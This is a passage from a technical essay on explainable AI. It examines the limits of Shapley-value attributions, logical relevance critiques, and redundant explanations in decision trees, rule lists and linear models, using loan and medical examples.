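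The program computes the Shapley values of its chosen value function exactly, but its walk down the tree only approximates the model's expected output given the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi found the assumptions unclear, so they asked Lundberg, who replied that the method implicitly takes the distribution of features from the tree.

### The choice the axioms leave open

The axioms determine how to divide the earnings once $v$ is fixed, but not what a model outputs when someone's debt is missing. Most models cannot run with a blank entry, so the analyst has to fill it in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common rules for doing this and write that the choice of rule is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

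The first rule, conditioning, averages the output over people who share the applicant's known features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

The second breaks the correlation between known and unknown features. It keeps the applicant's known values and draws the rest from the whole population, whether or not the combination is realistic:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the unknown features. The third takes the missing values from a single reference case, such as a typical borrower. Researchers also call the first rule "observational" and the second "marginal" or "interventional".

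Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example in which the first two rules disagree about whether a feature matters at all. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$. Suppose the two features are reports from two credit bureaus on whether someone has missed a payment, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and half of all applicants have missed one. For an applicant who has, the values are:

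| Known features | Breaking the correlation | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of $x_1$** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of $x_2$** | **0** | **0.25** |

The second bureau's report gets no credit if we break the correlation, because the model doesn't use it. It gets half the credit if we condition instead, because anyone who sees it can infer the first report.

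Janzing and colleagues explain that the second result doesn't violate the dummy axiom, though it appears to, because the axiom applies to $v$ and not to the model $f$. Under conditioning, learning $x_2$ changes $v$, so $x_2$ is not a dummy in the game even though it is irrelevant to the model. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses every feature that receives credit, though a user would probably assume it does.

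They conclude that breaking the correlation is the right rule. The inputs are causes of the output in the sense that changing an input can change what the program computes, and the way to measure that effect is to set one input and leave the others undisturbed. This does not require knowing how income affects debt in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning and then broken the correlation as an approximation. On this view, the approximation was better than the definition, and researchers who worked to estimate the conditional version more accurately were making SHAP worse.

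Those researchers have a serious objection, which is that breaking the correlation means running the model on combinations that never occur, such as an applicant with a missed payment at one bureau and a clean record at the other. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, argues that the model's output for such inputs has little practical relevance and can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that the model has to extrapolate there, since it saw nothing similar in training. This does no harm in the two-bureau example because the model ignores the second report, but a large ensemble could output almost anything for a 19-year-old borrower with 30 years of credit history.

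Conditioning has its own practical difficulty, since the analyst usually doesn't know the conditional distribution. Estimating it well remains an active problem, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a recent attempt. Estimating it directly from the training data can fail badly. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if none of an applicant's exact values occurs elsewhere in the data, any one feature identifies her. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with an equal share, whatever the model does. Their linear model, trained on records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten features. Conditioning on the data gave credit to the other seven as well, and after they added a tiny amount of noise, all ten received identical attributions.

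### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers had used the Shapley value with retrained models, conditional averages, independent features and single reference cases, and had got very different results. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer any particular explanation. They propose using a single reference case, and they prove a new uniqueness theorem for this method by adding axioms about the model itself. One of these axioms requires that changing a feature's units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves its attribution unchanged.

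Even this theorem depends on accepting the additional axioms. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from the reference case to the input, also satisfies efficiency, dummy, linearity and symmetry. For the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$, with a reference of zero, it assigns 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while the Shapley calculation assigns 170 and 46. The user must also choose the reference case. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this an advantage because a bank could give the reference borrower the applicant's own age, so that all the credit goes to features she can change. But the bank can also use this choice to influence which features appear responsible.

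In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, take a more conciliatory view. They argue that breaking the correlation describes the model, while conditioning also reflects relationships in the data, so the user should choose the rule that fits what she wants to know.

Their first case is a loan model, a logistic regression trained on data from the lender LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the ranking that came from breaking the correlation. In a linear model, breaking the correlation gives feature $i$ the attribution $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its average, which is exactly how much the model's score falls when the feature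 moves to its average. The experiment therefore only confirms what the algebra already implies, that this version describes the effect of changing the model's inputs. It doesn't show whether an applicant could change one feature without changing others.

For the second case, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by the conditional version recovered more of the 40, because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment would want this. But a different training penalty made the model spread its weight over correlated genes, and attributions from the version that breaks correlations then reflected those correlations better too, so changing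 the model can partly substitute for changing the explanation method.

The same attribution can be useful or misleading depending on the question. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index. Conditioning still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They suggest that an auditor could use this to detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers excluded. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking for fairness might see the credit and wrongly believe that the model reads the excluded feature. Both are right, so the auditor needs to know which rule produced the attribution. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes attributions should state such assumptions.

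### Exact sums and incomplete fidelity

The axioms strengthen the defense against Rudin. Shapley attributions have a stated definition, so two analysts who agree on the model, the value function and the reference data must agree on the numbers. For trees, they can compute those numbers without sampling error. The numbers also add up to the prediction, so no part of the risk goes unassigned. If the value function breaks the correlations between features, a feature that the model ignores gets an attribution of zero, which answers Rudin's complaint that a surrogate may use different features from the model. Attributions from a conditional value function remain open to that complaint.

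But the exact match covers only the total. In the loan example, the additive explanation is

$$g=0.10+0.30\,z_{\text{income}}+0.20\,z_{\text{debt}}$$

The additive explanation matches the model's output when both features are known (0.60) and when neither is (0.10). With income alone it gives 0.40 instead of the model's 0.30, and with debt alone it gives 0.30 instead of 0.20. Local accuracy permits these errors because it requires a match only at the input being explained.

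The errors matter to the applicant. Suppose treating a feature as "unknown" means setting it to a typical borrower's value. If she brings her debt down to the typical level, the model's risk falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The attribution for debt is only 0.20, so she might expect to end up at 0.40. She would be right if the model output 0.40 with income alone and 0.30 with debt alone. Both models produce identical attributions, so she can't tell from her explanation which one the bank uses. Impossibility theorems generalize this kind of failure.

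Lundberg and colleagues partly address this problem by using SHAP interaction values, which report the effects of pairs of features separately. For this applicant, the values would be 0.20 for income, 0.10 for debt and 0.20 for the combination, which is enough to recover all four outputs. With more features, three or more may interact, and pairwise values may not be enough to recover every output. An explanation could also include every larger group, but with 30 features that would take more than a billion numbers for a single loan application.

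## Theorems on where Shapley attributions mislead

The applicant in the loan example could not tell from her attributions how much paying down her debts would lower her risk. Several theorems show that this problem extends well beyond that example. They don't settle whether the fault lies with Shapley values or with the questions people use them to answer.

### Dividing a payoff and explaining a prediction

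Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that axioms for sharing payoffs suit explanation, because a prediction, unlike money that people earn together, does not have to be divided. They are most doubtful about additivity, called linearity in Shapley's list, which concerns the sum of two games. The Shapley value is unique only if we accept this axiom, yet adding two games has no obvious meaning. They cite a textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

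Without the additivity axiom, we could give nothing to features that never contribute and divide the total attribution equally among the others. In a linear credit-scoring model, income and debt would then get equal attributions however different their weights, which is useless. So additivity is valuable when the model is itself a sum.

Shapley values are much less helpful when a model multiplies its features than when it adds them. Take $f=x_1x_2x_3$, where the features are independent and each has mean zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so the value function stays at zero until all three are known. Each feature therefore gets a third of the output, whatever its value. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative about this model as an equal split of the output would be about a linear one.

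An equal division is correct in one sense, because returning any one of the three features to its average would reduce the output to zero. But it doesn't show the effect of small changes. At $(1,1,100)$ the output is 100, and adding 1 to the first feature doubles it, while adding 1 to the third raises it by 1%. Reporting interactions, as Lundberg and colleagues proposed, partly fixes this. For a product of two such features, the interaction values assign the whole output to the pair and nothing to either feature alone, so the reader at least learns that the two contribute only together.

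Under conditioning, attributions also depend on how many columns contain the same information. Suppose the bank in the loan example stores each applicant's debt twice. The predictions don't change, but the attribution for income rises from 0.30 to 0.33, and the attribution for debt falls from 0.20 to 0.17, split equally between the two copies. As Kumar and colleagues point out, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different numbers. One proposed solution gives all the credit to whichever column causes the other, but the attributions then depend on what the analyst believes about causes.

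Their simplest example has only one feature, $x$. The score $2-(x-1)^2$ peaks at $x=1$ and averages zero if $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. Someone at the peak scores 2, so her attribution is +2. She might conclude that raising $x$ further would raise her score, but any change in $x$ would lower it.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's prediction and the model's average prediction over some baseline data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

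Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would lower her predicted risk or raise it. She sees only the attributions, and she may use any rule she likes to decide, including one that involves tossing a coin. Let $p$ be the probability that she answers "lower" when that is true, and $q$ the probability that she answers "raise" when that is true, each taken for the model that is worst for her rule. The theorem says that

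$$p+q\le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves $p+q=1$. The same limit applies to any other pair of claims about how the model behaves as one feature varies within a window around her value.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary around her value and that some of the baseline data lie outside the window. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behavior in question inside the window with piecewise linear behavior outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

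To see why the theorem holds, suppose two models use only income, and both give the applicant a risk of 0.35 at her income of £30,000. Between £25,000 and £35,000, risk falls with income in one model and rises in the other. Outside that range, we can choose the two curves so that both models average 0.20 over the population. By completeness, the attribution to income is then +0.15 in both models, so she can't use it to tell them apart. The attribution depends on how the model treats people whose incomes are far from hers because it compares her with the population.

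This is a worst-case result, and Shapley attributions might mislead much less on a real bank's model than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also arises in ordinary cases. For the simple curves $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline within a certain range, they prove that the attribution at $x=1$ has the wrong sign for the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

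They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted which way the output would change, or which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

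A defender of SHAP can reply that this is the wrong question to ask, because SHAP compares an applicant with the population, not with herself on a slightly higher income. When Chen and colleagues asked what happens if features move to the population average, the attributions did well, though they used a linear model. I think the defender is right about what SHAP measures, but researchers do use it to answer the first question. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result.

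The remedy they propose is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, an auditor can try $n$ random values of it within a window of width $\delta$ and see whether the output moves. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, this test never gives a false alarm, and it detects a reaction of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

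$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, a window of 5% and a reaction of 1%, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The impossibility result still holds for SHAP even when there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

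Running a trained model repeatedly is itself a post-hoc method, so the theorem gives little support to the view that people should give up on explaining black boxes. It does count against explaining a model by inferring its local behavior from complete and linear attributions alone.

### Credit for features that made no difference

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) start from a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

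One of their classifiers has three yes-or-no features:

$$(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(\neg x_1\wedge x_3)$$

We can read this as a lending rule. For an existing customer ($x_1=1$), the bank approves the loan if her account record is good ($x_2=1$). For a new customer, it approves the loan if her credit bureau report is good ($x_3=1$). An existing customer with a poor account record and a good bureau report is therefore refused. Her status and account record guarantee the refusal. The bureau report is irrelevant, since the bank consults it only for new customers.

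Writing 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and treating all combinations of features as equally common, the value function is:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Status | 0.50 |
| Record | 0.25 |
| Report | 0.75 |
| Status and record | 0 |
| Status and report | 0.50 |
| Record and report | 0.50 |
| All three | 0 |

The Shapley formula gives −0.25 to status, −0.375 to the account record and +0.125 to the bureau report. The report gets credit because the formula averages over all orders, including those where the report comes before her status. In those orders, the calculation still allows for her being a new customer, for whom a good report makes approval more likely.

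The irrelevant feature at least ranks last in this example. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes an even smaller model in which the ranking is wrong. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. If the first is 0, it outputs 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0.

When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output of 1. Yet learning the first input raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if it is learned before the second, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it is learned after. These changes cancel, so the first input's Shapley value is zero, while the second input's is 0.25. A reader would conclude from these attributions that only the second input mattered. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports a proof that irrelevant features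 can also outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

Changing the usual rule for handling unknown features doesn't fix this. The inputs are independent, so conditioning on the known features gives the same attributions as breaking their correlation with the unknown ones. Using a single reference case with both inputs at 0 gives 0.5 to the first input and 1 to the second, which still ranks them in the wrong order.

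*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the objection that the critics' examples are tiny and artificial. It argues that computing exact Shapley values is impractical for many complex classifiers, and reports that initial experiments on publicly available classifiers showed the same problem. These experiments show that such errors occur outside invented examples, but not how common they are in the large models that banks and hospitals use.

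I think a better defense is that relevance concerns what guaranteed this decision, while the Shapley value concerns how each feature moves the expected output away from the average. The +0.125 is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the bank ever uses bureau reports, but it misleads the refused customer by suggesting that her bureau report counted in her favor when the bank never looked at it.

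### Corrected scores

The critics changed their diagnosis within a year. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed, and suggested that the calculation counts sets of features it should exclude. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead traced the problem to the value function, which would mean that the Shapley formula and its axioms can stay.

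*The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a new value function modeled on those that game theorists use to measure voting power. A coalition of voters wins if it has enough votes to pass a motion. Similarly, a set of features gets the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Applying this to the two examples gives:

| Feature | Relevant? | Standard score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
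| Loan rule: status | Yes | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Loan rule: record | Yes | −0.375 | 0.5 |
| Loan rule: report | No | 0.125 | 0 |
| Two-input model: first input | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Two-input model: second input | No | 0.25 | 0 |

The corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant, and they no longer add up to the gap between her prediction and the average. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* reports that they are also at least as hard to compute as the standard scores. The paper proposes simple changes to the SHAP software, but these secure only some of the desired properties.

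A guarantee is also a demanding standard, because it has to hold for every combination of the other features, including unrealistic ones, unless the analyst specifies which combinations can occur. Marques-Silva (2024) acknowledges in *Logic-Based Explainability* that the sets of features that guarantee a prediction can be too large for people to understand. He describes research on smaller sets that make the prediction highly probable instead of certain.

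### What an explanation rules out

The theorems so far concern attributions, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what any explanation of a single prediction adds to the prediction. This depends on what the recipient already knows about the model.

Suppose an applicant knows that the bank's model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as decision trees of any depth. The bank tells her that her predicted risk is 0.35, which leaves the models in $\mathcal{F}$ that give her that risk. Then it sends her an explanation, which leaves only the models that would also have produced that explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex than the first:

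$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

$R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best-fitting function in a set can match random labels on $n$ data points. An explanation can rule out some models without being informative in this sense. A decision tree's gradient, for example, is zero except on the boundaries between leaves. Reporting a gradient of zero rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at the applicant's data, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set can.

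For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function, so a gradient explanation is as informative as possible. But if the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles around the straight line, the gradient is no longer informative. We can give any such model the reported gradient at the applicant by changing it only in a very small region around them.

Günther and colleagues obtain similar results for other methods:

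| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | one with small gradients and curvature |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | one whose output changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | any decision tree | a decision tree of small depth |

A developer could therefore make explanations informative by disclosing how smooth or simple the model is, or by stating that an explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant and not just for her exact data. Either way, someone has to check the claim, which is difficult when the bank has an interest in the answer.

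Günther and colleagues go further and say that without such assurances, current explanations of single predictions are meaningless. I think that is too strong. The £45,000 counterfactual still correctly answers a question the applicant may care about, even if it reveals almost nothing about how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues' definition measures knowledge of the model as a whole, which matters more to a regulator than to the applicant.

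They also conjecture that a model with useful local explanations at every point must already be simple. This resembles Rudin's dilemma, and for SHAP on a single shallow tree it is nearly the same, because people can usually read such a tree without SHAP. But the other conditions don't require a model that people can read. For example, a network with millions of weights can have an output that changes slowly, even though nobody could read the network.

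### Uses the theorems exclude and uses they leave

The results rule out using a list of Shapley values as advice. An applicant can't infer from a positive attribution whether to raise or lower a feature, or from the ranking which features settled her case. An auditor also can't treat a near-zero attribution for a feature as grounds for clearing a model.

The reverse inference is safer. If the value function breaks correlations between features and the calculation is exact, a nonzero attribution proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. A developer who finds a nonzero attribution for a hospital's side marker then knows that the model uses the marker, but she still has to run the model on altered images to learn when it matters.

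*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives another reason to distrust rankings of correlated features. Its short, computer-verified proof shows that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally accurate models rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, a single ranking for both models must either be wrong about one model or leave the pair unranked. This is a problem for a biologist who wants to learn which genes matter from whichever model she happened to train, but less so for an auditor who only has to describe the model a hospital uses. Switching to a readable model, such as a sparse linear one, doesn't avoid the problem.

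Shapley values remain a sound way to compare a case with a stated baseline, and they describe additive models well because those models have no interactions to misreport. They can also suggest what to test next, but those tests require running the model, which an auditor may be able to do and a rejected applicant who has only the Shapley values can't.

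## Formal results on how transparent simple models are

Lipton doubted that simple models are always readable, because "transparency" can refer to at least three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation for one input, using the model's parameters, in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning on its own. The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model settles on a unique solution, but nobody has such a proof for deep networks.

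A linear credit model with five ordinary features, such as income and debt, is simulatable, decomposable and algorithmically transparent. With 5,000 features it is no longer simulatable, because nobody can add up 5,000 products in a reasonable time. A linear model also stops being decomposable if its inputs are heavily engineered. For example, one input might be the logarithm of the ratio between two average balances, minus the regional average of that logarithm. Its weight may be easy to look up but has no intuitive meaning. Lipton observed that designers often need such inputs to make a linear model as accurate as a network that works on nearly raw data. A bank that switches from the network to the linear model may therefore gain algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability.

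Trees raise a different problem, because the work of following one prediction depends on the length of its path, not the size of the tree. A person can follow one applicant through ten tests even if the tree has a thousand leaves.

Full access to a calculation doesn't make it readable. Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that a developer could print all the weights and activations of a neural network. The printout would be perfectly faithful to the model, but nobody could understand it unless the problem was trivial.

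### Superfluous conditions in trees and lists

A decision tree comes with an obvious explanation for each prediction, namely the path of tests and answers that led to it. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, showed that such a path may contain conditions the prediction doesn't need. Their smallest example is the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\vee x_2$$

which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment ($x_1=1$) or has high debt ($x_2=1$). Its tree tests for missed payments first, and tests for debt only if there are none. An applicant with a clean record and high debt follows the path $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$. Read literally, the path gives her clean record as part of the reason for her refusal. In fact $x_2=1$ is enough, because the bank would have refused her whatever her payment record.

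Testing debt first would only move the problem to applicants with low debt and a missed payment. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that no ordering avoids the problem, however many grounds for refusal there are. Suppose a tree computes the function that outputs 1 if any of $m$ features is 1. Whichever feature it tests first, a 1 determines the output, and a 0 leaves the same kind of function on the remaining $m-1$ features. The tree must continue this way until it has tested every feature, so one path consists of $m-1$ zeros followed by a 1, even though that 1 alone guarantees the output. This holds for every tree that computes the function correctly, so better training cannot remove the redundant conditions.

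A program can remove the surplus features afterwards. For each leaf with a different prediction, it lists the features on which the applicant's path contradicts the path to that leaf. Then it looks for a set of features that includes at least one from every list, with none that could be dropped. In the loan example, only the leaf at $x_1=0$, $x_2=0$ predicts approval. The applicant's path contradicts the path to that leaf only on debt, so debt is the whole explanation. In tests by Izza and colleagues, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for one set of trees and 0.29 seconds for another.

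They also measured how common superfluous conditions are, using 80 public datasets. In trees from Interpretable AI, a package meant to produce readable trees, an average of 32.1% of paths had at least one superfluous condition, even with the depth limited to six. For an older program called ITI, the average was 46.9%. The 2022 article gives the same averages for 67 datasets, so they are best read as approximate. The share varied widely between trees. On a lending dataset, 73% of the 23 paths in the Interpretable AI tree had superfluous conditions. Those paths covered 80% of all possible combinations of inputs, though not necessarily 80% of real borrowers.

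A path with one unnecessary condition counts the same in these percentages as a path with thirty. In the lending tree, on average, one in four features on the redundant paths was superfluous, which a careful reader might tolerate. Redundancy is much worse in deep trees. Izza and colleagues report a path of length 40 in a tree for thyroid disease, where five or six features guarantee the prediction.

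Rudin could reply that she recommends small trees optimized for sparsity, not whatever a standard program produces. The 2022 article therefore examines four published trees from optimal sparse methods that Rudin helped to develop. Between 55% and 75% of their paths are redundant. One path has five conditions although two are enough. In a tree that predicts re-arrest from the COMPAS data, three of the five paths contain a superfluous feature. The article also lists 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, all with at least one redundant path.

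Paths can leave out sufficient reasons as well as include unnecessary ones. In another example from the 2020 paper, all four features equal 1 and the path tests only $x_1$ and $x_3$. The combination of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ also guarantees the same prediction, but no path in the tree shows it. A successful applicant who reads her path might think her approval depended on $x_1$, when she would have been approved without it.

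An unordered list of grounds for refusal escapes the theorem about trees. "Missed a payment" and "high debt" can stand on separate lines, and each is a complete reason by itself. Rudin's credit example has this form. The difficulty returns when a list has to be read in order and its rules lead to different predictions. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, extends the objection to such lists, and one of his examples shows how far a rule can be from a reason:

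| Line | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 1 |
| 2 | $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$ | 0 |
| 3 | $x_3$ but not $x_1$ | 1 |
| 4 | $x_4$ and $x_6$ | 0 |
| 5 | neither $x_1$ nor $x_3$ | 1 |
| 6 | $x_6$ | 0 |
| 7 | anything else | 1 |

If every feature is 0, line 5 decides the case and outputs 1. Its condition, that $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 0, doesn't guarantee that output, because line 4 comes first and outputs 0 whenever $x_4$ and $x_6$ are both 1. The simplest sufficient reason is that $x_6$ is 0, since every line that outputs 0 requires $x_6$ to be 1. Line 5 doesn't mention $x_6$, so someone who quotes that line to explain the decision would give an insufficient reason and leave out the simplest sufficient one.

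Rudin's three-rule list for re-arrest does not have this defect. All three rules predict arrest, so their order doesn't matter, and no rule contains a condition that could be dropped. The objection is strong against the claim that every tree or rule list explains itself, but much weaker against the short lists that Rudin offers as good examples.

It also depends on the definition of interpretability. Izza and colleagues equate interpretability with short explanations, while acknowledging that the concept is subjective and has no rigorous definition. The path is a true and complete account of the steps the program took, including the test of the applicant's payment record, but it doesn't tell her what she would have to change. In a small tree she might work that out by checking the other branches, though it would take experiments to find out whether people do this.

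### Weights that mislead in linear models

A linear model has no path to shorten, but its weights invite a different mistake. Suppose a bank wants to estimate how financially strained its customers are. One feature is the size of a customer's overdraft in December, which equals her strain plus her holiday spending. Another feature records her holiday spending. If strain and holiday spending are independent, then

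$$x_1=\text{strain}+\text{holiday spending},\qquad x_2=\text{holiday spending}$$

and the best linear model is $x_1-x_2$, which recovers her strain exactly. The weights are 1 and −1. A reader who sees the −1 would naturally conclude that people who spend heavily on holidays tend to be less strained, yet the two are unrelated.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it helps the model only by cancelling noise in another feature. If both components have a variance of 1, the best model without $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, and its mean squared error is 0.5 instead of zero. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) used such examples in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn researchers against reading weights as a map of where a signal is. A brain sensor that records only interference may get a large weight because the model subtracts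 its signal from that of a useful sensor.

They also proposed a correction, which replaces each weight with a measure of how the feature varies with the model's output $\hat y$:

$$a_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,\hat y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}$$

In the overdraft example, this gives 1 for the overdraft and 0 for holiday spending. The calculation needs the covariances in the data, which the weights don't show. So anyone who wants to know which features are related to strain has to do a further calculation, even though the model has only two parameters.

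Standard explanation methods don't help much here. Suppose a customer's strain is 2 and her holiday spending is 1, both measured from their averages, so her overdraft is 3. Shapley values that break the correlation between the features give +3 to the overdraft and −1 to holiday spending. If strain and holiday spending each follow a standard normal distribution, conditional Shapley values give +1.75 and +0.25. Both versions give holiday spending a nonzero value even though it is unrelated to strain, and the two values have opposite signs. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a range of popular methods on a similar problem with two features. Most of the methods gave some importance to the suppressor.

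The weight of −1 is correct. For a given overdraft, more holiday spending should lower the estimate, because it leaves less of the overdraft for strain to explain. The mistake is to read the weight as a fact about customers rather than about the calculation. People can make this mistake with any model, readable or not, so suppressors give no reason to prefer a black box. They do undermine the assumption that a domain expert can check a linear model by judging whether the sign of each weight looks plausible. An expert might delete holiday spending because its weight looks wrong, which would make the model worse.

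Weights can also land on irrelevant features because a straight line is the wrong shape. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation that accompanied TreeExplainer. They took real records of 14,407 people from a US health survey, with 79 features each, and replaced the real outcome with an invented risk that depended only on age and body mass index:

$$\text{risk}=\sigma\bigl(\text{line in age}+(1-p)\cdot\text{line in BMI}+p\cdot\text{parabola in BMI}\bigr)$$

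Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At $p=0$ both effects are straight lines. At $p=1$ the effect of body mass index is U-shaped, so very thin and very heavy people both have a high risk. The researchers created eleven datasets, with $p$ rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and fitted a logistic regression and an ensemble of boosted trees to each. To measure how much a model relied on the 77 irrelevant features, they summed those features' absolute SHAP values over all the people.

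As the curve bent, the regression put increasing weight on irrelevant features. It could not fit a U-shaped curve, so it used other columns nonlinearly related to age and body mass index as partial substitutes, which slightly improved its predictions. The boosted trees used only age and body mass index at every value of $p$. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, because the regression predicted better than the trees while the bend was small. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that when the two kinds of model are equally accurate, the trees are preferable because they learn a relationship closer to the process that generated the data.

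The comparison is biased towards that conclusion because the invented risk is a logistic function of one curve for age plus one curve for body mass index, which is the form of an additive model. An additive model could represent the risk with only those two curves, and people could read both. The simulation is good evidence against fitting straight lines to curved relationships, but it doesn't show that an analyst has to give up readable models to avoid the problem. The simulated outcomes also contained no random noise, while real mortality data contain a lot of it.

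### Several drawings of one additive model

Additive models avoid the straight-line problem, but once they include terms for pairs of features, one model can have many different pictures. Take two features that are each 0 or 1, independent and evenly distributed, and a model that outputs their product $x_1x_2$. An analyst can draw it as an interaction with no individual curves at all. She can also write it as

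$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)+\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

which gives two rising curves and a smaller interaction. The two versions agree on every input:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | All interaction | Constant | Curve for $x_1$ | Curve for $x_2$ | Smaller interaction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
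| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Someone who looks only at the curves would conclude from the first drawing that neither feature matters by itself, and from the second that each one raises the output. The curve for $x_1$ could even fall, because $x_1x_2$ also equals $-x_1$ plus the interaction $x_1(1+x_2)$, although raising $x_1$ never lowers the model's output. If the output were a risk score, a doctor might take the falling curve to mean that the feature protects patients.

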